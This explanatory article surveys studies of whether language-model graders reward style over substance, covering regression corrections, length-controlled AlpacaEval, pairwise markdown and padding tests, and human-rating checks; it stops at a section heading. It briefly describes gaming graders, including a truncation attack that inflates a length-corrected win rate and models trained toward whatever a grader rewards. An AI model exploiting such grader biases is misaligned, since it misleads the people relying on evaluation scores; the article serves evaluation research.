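# Do AI graders reward style over substance? How rewriting tests and human ratings check model-graded scores

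## What a model grader does and what counts as a style effect

Model grading means using a language model to evaluate the output of another AI system or of a person. The scoring model is called a grader, LLM judge, autograder or evaluator. Developers use graders to rank chatbots on benchmarks, monitor products and supply the reward signal when they train new models. Testing companies have begun to use them on student writing.

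The main appeal of a model grader is its low cost. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier ways to evaluate answers. Experts could read every answer, which was thorough but slow, expensive and not always consistent. Or a program could count the words that an output shared with a reference text, as the metrics BLEU and ROUGE do for translations and summaries, which was fast but missed most of what makes a text good. A model grader is supposed to come close to an expert's reading at close to the cost of a program. But it may also give an answer points for being long, neatly formatted or confident, whether or not the answer is right.

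### From an answer to a score

Gu and colleagues write the grading procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the context around it, ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the language model, and E is the output, which can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence. The context usually includes the question and a rubric (the written scoring criteria), and may include a reference answer if the question has a known solution. The model generates text from this prompt as it would from any other, and a program extracts the verdict. The prompt contains the whole answer, including headings and apologies, and no step removes the parts the rubric doesn't mention.

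The main choice in setting up a grader is whether to give it one answer or two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example question that asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), which is 11. In single-answer grading, often called pointwise, the prompt contains the question, one answer and an instruction such as "rate the correctness of this answer from 1 to 5", and the grader might return a 5. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two answers. One might multiply the components and add them in two lines, while the other explains the same calculation in chatty sentences. The grader returns the better answer or, if the instructions allow it, a tie.

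Gu and colleagues list score scales of 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10, as well as continuous scores from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Some pairwise prompts force a choice, some allow a tie, and some split the tie into "both good" and "both bad".

These details affect how style can influence the results. If two answers are equally correct and the prompt forces a choice, something other than correctness has to decide the verdict, and that can easily be length or layout. A tie option lets the grader avoid choosing, but the grader may still pick a winner. Pairwise verdicts also don't record the strength of a preference, so a slight preference and a strong one both count as one win. Single-answer scores can show the size of a difference, but on a three-point scale, a style preference worth a third of a point may disappear in rounding for most answers and change the score of the few near a boundary.

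Scoring and pairwise comparison each have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite work in which graders matched people more closely in pairwise comparisons than in scores, and Ye and colleagues point out that a grader without a reference answer struggles to give an objective score. But a pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so careful studies run each pair in both orders.

### Where style ends and substance begins

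Substance is the part of an answer that the evaluation is supposed to score, such as correctness, safety or depth. Style is how the answer presents it. The distinction depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so you can't draw it from the text alone. Markdown headings have no bearing on whether a proof is valid, so a grader that adds a point for them makes a mistake. But if a rubric for patient health advice includes readability, short sentences and a clear order of steps deserve points, and removing them makes the answer worse.

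In educational testing, the first situation is called construct-irrelevant variance. The *construct* is the ability or quality that a test's designers want to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the score differences that comes from something else. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick describes it as "excess reliable variance". "Reliable" here means that these differences come back every time the test runs.

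Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A history test written in needlessly hard prose has irrelevant difficulty, because weak readers get scores that are too low for what they know. A test with stray clues in its questions has irrelevant easiness, because some people get scores that are too high. Similarly, on a model-graded mathematics benchmark, a system that writes in plain paragraphs may lose points, and a system that bolds its conclusions may gain some.

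He also warns that deciding what is irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had defined a broader goal, called mathematical power, that includes communication. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, similarly treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, not of the test itself. So whether formatting counts as style or substance depends on what the score will be used to claim.

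For example, Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their own company's scoring system, built on GPT-5-series models, for an exam of personal and professional skills. One item describes two friends who are clashing over the schedule of a group project and asks how they could have planned it better with the group. Answers are scored for collaboration. Spelling, grammar and organisation are not meant to count, although they would in a language exam.

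Walsh and Ivan then appended a stock sentence to each response, saying that the student would approach the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental way. The mean score rose slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. They classify the sentence as "meaningless text" but acknowledge that it adds some meaning. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since the sentence is formulaic but still says something about collaboration. The definition of style doesn't settle whether the increase is a style effect, so someone has to decide what the exam should reward.

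With those complications in view, a style effect is a change in a grader's score that style causes while the substance stays the same and the rubric does not include style. Researchers have looked for such effects in a fairly stable set of features:

| Feature | What differs between two answers | When it is substance instead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One answer restates its points or pads them | The task sets a word limit or calls for a full explanation |
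| Lists and markdown | Headings, bullets and bold type against plain paragraphs | The user needs a table or a checklist |
| Fluency | Smooth sentences against clumsy ones | The evaluation is of translation or prose |
| Grammar and register | Spelling slips, or a casual tone against a formal one | The exam is a language test |
| Expressed confidence | "Undoubtedly" against "probably" | The evaluation is of how well stated certainty matches accuracy |
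| Apology | "I'm sorry, but" before a refusal, or no such opening | The rubric for a customer-service reply includes courtesy |

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a wider set of twelve biases, seven of which concern the surface of the answer. These include length, formatting, assertiveness, invented citations, agreement with the user, emotional tone and precise-looking detail. Neither this set nor the set of twelve biases that Ye and colleagues define includes apology.

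Expressed confidence is the hardest entry in the table to classify as style. Changing "the drug probably works" to "the drug certainly works" alters the claim as well as the tone, and if the evidence is thin, only the first version is accurate.

### Random noise and a consistent lean

A grader can be wrong for reasons unrelated to style. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. They call this a judgment error, a failure of knowledge or reasoning. They define judgment bias as a systematic change in the verdict when task-related quality stays fixed and only irrelevant attributes vary. The distinction matters in practice because a more knowledgeable grader should make fewer judgment errors but may still favour bullet points.

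Model graders are also noisy. The same grader may give the same answer a 3 and then a 4, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise but does not correct a consistent bias. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, independent researcher Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve model graders, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, score student essays three times each (one grader covered only the Portuguese essays). Most graders scored consistently with one or two calls, but repetition did not make them as accurate as a second trained human scorer. On a Brazilian exam with a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart, even though all twelve correlated about equally well with human scores.

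Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same pattern for the order of answers. Two of the 21 graders they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring one position. A grader that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts don't depend on the quality of the answers.

How much harm a lean does depends on what the scores are for. Suppose two AI systems answer the same questions and one grader scores both. As a simplification, treat the pieces as additive:

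gap in mean score = gap in substance + (points per unit of style × gap in style) + noise

The grader's general harshness cancels out because it lowers both systems' scores equally, though it would still matter for a fixed pass mark. The noise shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the middle term, for style, does not. It disappears only if the two systems write alike or the grader ignores style.

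Suppose a grader adds 0.3 points, on a ten-point scale, to any answer with a bulleted list. If system A uses lists in 80% of its answers and system B in 10%, A gains an average advantage of 0.21 points from formatting. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of one point, then with 100 questions the gap between the systems' average scores has a standard error of about 0.14 points, and the formatting advantage is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to about 0.014 points, and the same advantage looks like a statistically significant difference in quality. The larger benchmark makes the wrong conclusion more convincing. Statisticians call an error that affects the things being compared unequally a differential error.

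Two versions of the same model with similar habits would mostly avoid this problem. Systems from different developers may not, and neither will a model trained against the grader, since training can push it towards whatever the grader rewards.

Graders also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini graders and a Llama grader favoured answers that had grown longer without improving, a Claude grader leaned modestly towards the shorter version, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, was close to neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026. Newer graders may partly explain the different findings, but the study designs also differ. Norman and colleagues correlated length differences with verdicts on a standard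 set of chatbot answers under a single rubric, while the *Judging the Judges* result comes from pairs in which one answer was a deliberate expansion of the other.

### What the evidence has to answer

Results like these are hard to compare unless we know which of three questions each one addresses. Supporting a claim that a grader rewards style over substance requires answering all three.

The easiest question to test is whether the score changes with style. Researchers can look for a correlation between a feature such as length and the score in ordinary outputs, or they can rewrite an answer in a different style and score it again. A correlation alone proves little, because longer answers often contain more substance.

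Rewriting an answer to change its style can also change its meaning. An editor who lengthens an answer may add a reason, and one who shortens it may drop an important caveat. Ye and colleagues require that a rewrite keep the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its original meaning. They also require that the change be large enough to potentially expose a bias. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the rewrites most likely to change a score are also the most likely to have changed the content.

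If the rewrite passes inspection and the grader still scores it higher, people who know the subject and the rubric can score both versions without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the system. If their scores stay the same, the grader's extra points look like a style effect. If their scores also rise, the new version may be better for its purpose, or the polish may have swayed the people too. General agreement statistics can't replace this comparison. Sunkavalli's graders all correlated with human scores at between .47 and .56, but those correlations did not reveal the 219-point spread in how harshly the graders marked.

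## Studies of ordinary outputs: do scores follow style features?

The least intrusive way to look for a style effect is to study answers as AI systems wrote them. Researchers collect the answers along with the grader's scores or preferences, and use a program to count the words, headings, bullets and bold phrases in each one. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts the score from those counts, which shows how much the predicted score changes with each feature. The method works on existing benchmark scores and covers the kinds of answers that the grader scores in practice.

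The difficulty is that the answers also differ in quality. Suppose a grader's scores follow

score = a + b × quality + s × length + noise

where s is the style effect per unit of length. A researcher without a measure of quality has to regress the score on length alone, and the slope then comes out, on average, at s + b × d. Here d is the amount by which quality changes with each extra unit of length in that particular collection of answers.

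Suppose length is measured in hundreds of words and b is 1. If the grader ignores length but each extra hundred words comes with 0.3 points of real quality, the slope is 0.3 and the grader looks biased. If the grader adds 0.3 points per hundred words, but longer answers come from weaker systems and lose 0.3 points of quality per hundred words, the slope is zero and the bias doesn't show. *Judging the Judges* gives a similar warning about its comparison of answers from different developers' models, since one model may be more accurate or complete.

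A weak correlation is therefore hard to interpret. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of at most 0.15, with signs that differed between systems on the same kind of task. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two smaller models trained for the benchmark, but they didn't score higher. The study concludes that verbosity has a limited effect on its grader. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the grader rewarded GPT-5's answers for their length and those answers were worse on content.

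Style features also occur together. Long answers, for example, tend to contain more markdown, so when *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) added length to its regression of human votes on a French chatbot site, the apparent value of formatting shrank. The better studies of model graders differ mainly in how they handle the b × d term.

### Human raters in the same regression

One solution is to have people rate the same answers. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute put human and model graders into a single Bayesian generalised linear model. A generalised linear model adds up the effects of the predictors, as ordinary regression does, then uses a further function to turn the sum into the probability of a score or a preference. Because this one is Bayesian, it gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, which shows how uncertain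 the estimate is.

For scores from 1 to 10, the model is

score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

φ is a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly, and c is a list of cutpoints that divide this scale into the ten scores. The link between the two is logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ, where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a higher φ makes high scores more likely. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, which lets the step from 5 to 6 mean more than the step from 9 to 10. The grader variable is +1 for the model grader and −1 for the human, so 2β₁ is the full gap in harshness between them. The system variable is coded the same way, and a single fit estimates both how harsh the grader is and which of two AI systems is better.

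Length enters as another predictor. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues demonstrate this on pairwise preferences, where p is the probability that a grader picks the first system's answer:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁(system pair) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference

β₁ is the general advantage of one system over the other, and β₂ is each grader's tendency to pick whichever system is listed first. The length difference is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each grader has its own slope, β₃, and the slopes come from a shared normal distribution whose mean is above zero if graders generally favour longer answers.

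The grader-by-length interaction is the difference between the model grader's length slope and the human's. In an invented example, the slope is 0.4 per hundred tokens for the model grader and 0.1 for the human, and two otherwise evenly matched systems give answers that differ by 200 tokens. The log-odds of picking the longer answer are then 0.8 for the model grader and 0.2 for the human, so the model grader picks it 69% of the time and the human 55%. Both read the same answers, so any real advantage of the longer ones should affect both graders. The extra 14 percentage points may therefore be a style effect, while a slope that both graders share tells us little.

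All the worked results in *Skewed Score* come from simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence about any real grader. In the examples, a fictional researcher, Florence, has graded 100 answers by hand and wants a model to take over. The simulated model grader scores lower than she does, and system A beats system B. In the pairwise example, the length slope is positive, particularly for the model grader, and adding a length term to the formula clearly improves the fit. The framework also helps to explain disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below zero for the simulated scores. It rose substantially once the researchers subtracted each grader's average harshness, so the graders had disagreed mostly about how high to score overall.

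Dubois, Coppock and colleagues suggest treating graders as practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for the gap between them falls between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale. In an evenly matched pairwise comparison, a shift of 0.18 moves the win probability from 50% to about 54.5%.

They write that the model grader tends to select longer outputs "irrespective of their intrinsic quality", which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. The formula has a term for the pair of systems but none for the quality of the individual answer, so it can't distinguish an unusually good long answer from a padded one. Only the comparison with the human slope addresses this problem, and noisy choices can distort that comparison because they shrink the slopes in a logistic model. A tired human who picks at random half the time will have a flatter slope on length, which will make the model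 grader seem to favor length by comparison.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, ran a regression of this kind on real ratings. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained people and the nine models rated every answer on six dimensions, such as completeness and conciseness. The study mainly tested whether models favour their own answers, but it also examined length. The model graders gave longer answers higher scores, overall and on each dimension. This association "effectively disappears" when the regression includes the human rating.

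This is the most direct evidence that a raw length correlation can overstate a style effect, at least for graders of that generation, which newer models have since replaced. But controlling for human ratings doesn't remove a preference for length that graders and people share. If the human rating is quality + k × length, the coefficient on length in the combined regression is s − b × k, where b and s are the grader's own weights on quality and length. It therefore measures only how much more the grader rewards length than people do. Spiliopoulou and colleagues state that they treat human ratings as the baseline. Their graders' average scores also mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which left little room for a length effect to appear.

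### Subtracting length from the score

Benchmark operators usually don't have human ratings for every new system, so some of them estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The best-known case is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo grader compares each of a system's answers with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the system's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. (The Dubois here is Yann Dubois of Stanford, not the Magda Dubois of *Skewed Score*.)

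They fit a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts:

P(system m beats baseline b) = logistic[ θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. Δ is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and the tanh function flattens out, so going from a large gap to a very large one changes little. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

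corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

A model compared with itself still gets 50%, as it should.

The length correction made the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After correction, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while several open models that wrote long answers fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That gain is suggestive but not conclusive (the bootstrap p-value was 0.07), and the voters may reward length themselves.

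The researchers tested their own metric with an attack that makes the regression overcorrect for length. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Since every bad answer was now short, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

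GPT-4 Turbo is no longer a current grader, but the idea of correcting for style with regression has spread. Arena adds style terms to the regression it applies to human votes. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects reward models, the graders used in training, by fitting local regressions of reward on length, and checks the result with the length-controlled win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length influenced verdicts through the amount of information. If that holds generally, a length correction removes credit for information that many users want. The paper proposes a different adjustment, AdapAlpaca.

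A simpler version is now in use in medicine. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of clinical answers, subtracts a fixed amount per character from the rubric score:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

With c = 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, an answer loses about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, and an answer below 2,000 gains points at the same rate. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same formula to a related benchmark, HealthBench Hard, with a constant nearly three times as large. After adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Working backwards from these figures gives scores before adjustment of about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment therefore turns a three-point lead for KMed-31B into a sixteen-point lead for GPT-5.6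 Sol, so the result depends almost entirely on whether characters beyond 2,000 deserve the penalty.

Some evidence suggests that longer answers can score higher because of their content. *MDIA* (2026), a report on a diagnostic system built from several AI agents, sorted 525 of the system's HealthBench Professional answers by length. Those under 2,000 characters had the lowest mean score, 0.47, because they left out content that the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The lengths weren't assigned at random, so harder cases may account for some of the differences. Length penalties can also change how developers build their systems. Although the longer answers scored slightly higher, the developers told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters because the benchmark penalises answers beyond that length. The average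 answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

To set the size of its length penalty, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models answer the same cases under three prompts and fitted the slope of score on length across those conditions. This avoids comparing a terse system with a verbose one that is better or worse for other reasons. But a model that writes more under a different prompt also includes more content, so the slope still partly reflects substance. Any answer with a safety-critical error scored zero whatever its length, so a dangerous answer could not gain points by being short.

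### Answers known to be right or wrong

Some questions have an answer that a program or a reference key can check. Researchers can then hold correctness fixed and compare the grader's errors across styles, without asking people to rate anything. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple measure for pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong:

length bias = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when the right answer is shorter

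If a grader is correct in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, its length bias is +20 percentage points. A grader that ignored length should have a bias near zero, provided the two groups are equally hard.

The same study, whose graders compared answers to questions about images, found a related preference for the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the graders chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to only slightly above guessing. Ordinary accuracy figures hadn't revealed that the graders were relying on a shortcut that usually worked.

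In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, all since superseded, solved math problems from three datasets and then graded one another's solutions. The grader saw two solutions at a time and decided whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. It graded each pair in both orders.

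Stephan and colleagues then tested how far the verdicts followed surface patterns. For each of the four largest graders, they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdict from the two solutions, using either their words or their sequences of five to thirteen parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on). The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of verdicts correctly, and they concluded that graders judge largely independently of the reasoning.

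That conclusion is too strong. The result shows that style helps predict the verdict, but not that the graders used style. Between 50% and 55% of all verdicts were "both correct", so always guessing that answer would be right at least half the time, and part-of-speech patterns add roughly 15 to 22 percentage points. Even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from style, because a strong model writes in a recognisable way and is usually right. Each question also produced dozens of verdicts, so if the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned which questions are easy.

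A better test in the same paper uses only the pairs in which exactly one solution was correct. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B as the grader:

| Correct solution from | Wrong solution from | Dataset | Verdicts that were right | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B (second attempt) | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |
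| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |

The grader nearly always agreed with the stronger model when that model was right, but was usually wrong when the weaker model was right. Across all pairs of models, the gap in ability explained more than 78% of the variation in the grader's accuracy. Stephan and colleagues suggest that strong models express themselves more convincingly. The second row fits that idea, because the grader got only half of the pairs right when both answers came from the same model and there was no difference in house style to go by.

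But style isn't the only explanation. The cases where a very weak model beats a strong one are few and unusual. Some will be lucky guesses with bad working, and a grader that reads the working may reasonably reject them. Others may come from a faulty answer key. In the third row, the wrong solution was the grader's own, so the grader probably made the same mistake while grading.

A grader can also be less accurate on long answers because it misses errors in them, even if it doesn't favour length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length for four newer graders, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on three of six datasets, and the study describes the relationship as specific to each dataset. To tell whether a grader favours length or misses errors,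 the comparisons need to be grouped by which answer is longer, as in the image study.

For code, automated tests serve as the answer key. The most detailed example is *The effort halo*, from Faros AI, a company that sells software-engineering analytics and has a commercial interest in the subject. A model graded patches (proposed changes to a program) against a checklist without running them. Among patches that passed none of their tests, scores still differed by the system that wrote them. The system with the highest average on these failures, 0.86 out of 1, had solved 16% of the tasks, while one that had solved 33% had a lower average. Failed patches that GPT-4o wrote averaged 0.61 with one coding harness (the software that lets a model read and edit files) and 0.40 with another.

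Faros AI presents the harness comparison as holding ability constant, but a harness affects how good the code is as well as how it looks. Each system also fails on a different set of tasks, so the failures aren't strictly comparable. A test suite can also reject a working patch, and then a high score for that "failure" is correct. The company doesn't name its two grader models, and its results need independent replication.

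In its search for the cause, the company found that systems whose failed patches scored higher than expected also used more logging statements (correlation 0.71) and more error handling (0.54). This could mean that the grader rewarded patches for appearing thorough, but with seven systems, a correlation of 0.71 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When the company had a model add logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches without changing the faulty logic, the average score fell by 0.05.

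## Pairwise experiments: the same answer in two presentations

In a pairwise experiment, a researcher presents one answer in two ways, such as markdown and plain prose, and asks a grader which is better. The researcher makes the same kind of edit as Faros AI made to its patches, but the grader sees both versions side by side. Because the substance is equal, a grader that ignores style should call a tie or, if the prompt forbids ties, pick each version about half the time.

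Unlike the regressions, this design needs no estimate of quality, because both versions have the same quality. That is true only if they say the same thing, which reviewers have to check separately.

### Turning verdicts into a signed score

Researchers can summarise the verdicts as a signed bias score:

b = P(grader prefers the styled version) − P(grader prefers the other version)

The score b runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a grader compares 50 pairs, each with the same answer in markdown and in plain prose. It picks markdown 41 times, picks plain prose 3 times and calls 6 ties. Then b = 0.82 − 0.06 = +0.76. If a tie counts as half a win, markdown's win rate is (1 + b)/2, or 88%.

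A score of zero can come from 50 ties or from 25 wins each way. In the second case, the grader may be guessing, but it doesn't lean. Small samples also make the score imprecise. In the example above, the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.91. For a grader that scores near zero and rarely declares ties, the margin with 50 pairs is about ±0.28, so the test can detect a strong lean but can't rule out a modest one.

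Other studies count changed verdicts. Ye and colleagues built a framework called CALM that runs the grader with and without an added bias. Its robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The rate works for single-answer scores as well as pairs, but it doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. If 10 of 50 verdicts change, the rate is 80% whether all 10 moved towards the styled answer or five moved each way. Some verdicts would also change if the grader saw the same prompt again, so the robustness rate needs to be compared with a repeat run.

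In one CALM test, the grader compares an original answer with a refined one, and the researchers check whether its verdict changes when they tell it about the refinement. This avoids the rewriting problem because the answers' content is the same in both comparisons.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early version of the pairwise test. They lengthened 23 answers with repetitive list items and counted a failure whenever the grader preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two. All three models are long out of date, but later work has also found that graders differ so much that results for one are of little use in predicting how another will behave.

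### Markdown against plain prose

*Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, is the fullest recent test of formatting. It used 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer in both markdown and plain prose. Five graders then compared the two versions, using a minimal prompt that asked for a verdict (A, B or tie) and a reason. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five graders.

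These are the signed scores, where a positive number means a lean towards markdown:

| Grader | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

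Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every mathematics and factual answer, whichever version came first. GPT-4o looks almost neutral on average, but it leaned towards markdown on factual questions and against it in creative writing. Each topic score rests on only 20 verdicts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The topic pattern also suggests that graders may be responding to a real advantage in readability, a possibility Soumik acknowledges. Numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow but do little for a short story. The minimal prompt gives no rubric, so it doesn't specify whether clarity should count.

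The scores also depend on the order of the answers. In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first, so the style scores of 0.76 to 0.92 could reflect a preference for markdown, for the first answer, or for both. For the revision, Soumik added a copy of every pair with the prose answer first and averaged the scores from the two orders, which lowered the range to 0.10–0.76.

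That is a surprisingly large drop, given that the paper calls position bias negligible. Suppose GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with markdown first. To average 0.10, it must have scored −0.56 or lower with prose first, which means it was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. (This assumes that the revision kept the original verdicts.)

The paper measured position bias by showing the grader two identical answers, and no grader favoured either position by more than 0.04. But a grader can easily recognise identical texts and call a tie, whereas order can matter when the answers differ and it has to choose. On 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, Soumik had the graders judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which clearly favoured one position in Norman and colleagues' tests,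 also passed the identical-answer test here. So a pairwise study of style needs both orders even if its graders seem to have no position bias.

### A small check against human preferences

The graders' preference for markdown would be harder to call an error if people shared it. To check, Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would prefer to read and use. They saw the markdown rendered as headings and bullets, in an order randomised separately for each of them.

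The two people chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it chose prose in only 3% of pairs and called the rest ties. Its signed score is +0.70, compared with +0.14 for the two people.

The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, and chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time. They seem to have had no strong shared preference that the graders could have been reflecting. This supports the view that at least the two Gemini graders and Claude valued markdown more than readers do.

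The sample is very small, though. The reported margin of error on the human figure is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's. The order was randomised, but the raters could still see which version was in markdown, and one of the two had designed the study. A third volunteer picked the first response in all 30 pairs, and the study excluded those answers.

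Presentation order may also have affected the comparison. The graders' percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 30, which suggests that each grader judged each pair once, in only one order. This could explain why Llama's signed score is much higher here than its +0.40 over the full set, but so could the choice of pairs. A better study would use more raters who don't know the hypothesis and give them the graders' exact instructions. Sixty human verdicts are too few to show whether people in general reward formatting.

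### Longer answers and more complete answers

Length is harder to isolate than markdown because it is difficult to add words without adding content. *Judging the Judges* uses two kinds of pairs to separate length from content.

Each expansion pair compares a base answer, 64 words long on average, with a version of about 178 words that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to add elaboration but no new facts. The expected verdict is a tie. Each truncation pair compares a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of that length. The full answer contains more, so a good grader should prefer it.

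A grader that favors length regardless of content should pick the longer text in both sets. A grader that responds to content should be neutral on the expansion pairs, or lean towards the shorter answer, and still choose the full answer in the truncation pairs. A grader that responds to neither length nor content should score near zero on the first set and near 50% on the second.

The next table shows the lean towards the longer answer in the 50 expansion pairs under three prompts, and the share of the 25 truncation pairs in which the grader chose the full answer. The combined prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, and is run with the two answers in both orders.

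| Grader | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined prompt | Chose the full answer (basic prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o and Claude come closest to the grader that responds to content.

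The paper argues that high accuracy on the truncation pairs shows that the graders' preference isn't only about length. That doesn't follow for the two Gemini graders and Llama. A grader that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on these pairs, and so would one that always chose the first answer, because the full answer comes first in every pair. The combined results are more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which chose the full answers but showed no clear preference for the padded ones.

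In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the base. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a preference for whichever answer was longer, so about a third of the set doesn't test padding as intended. Elaboration without new facts can also be useful, since a worked explanation can help a reader who already has the facts.

### What reduced the lean and what didn't

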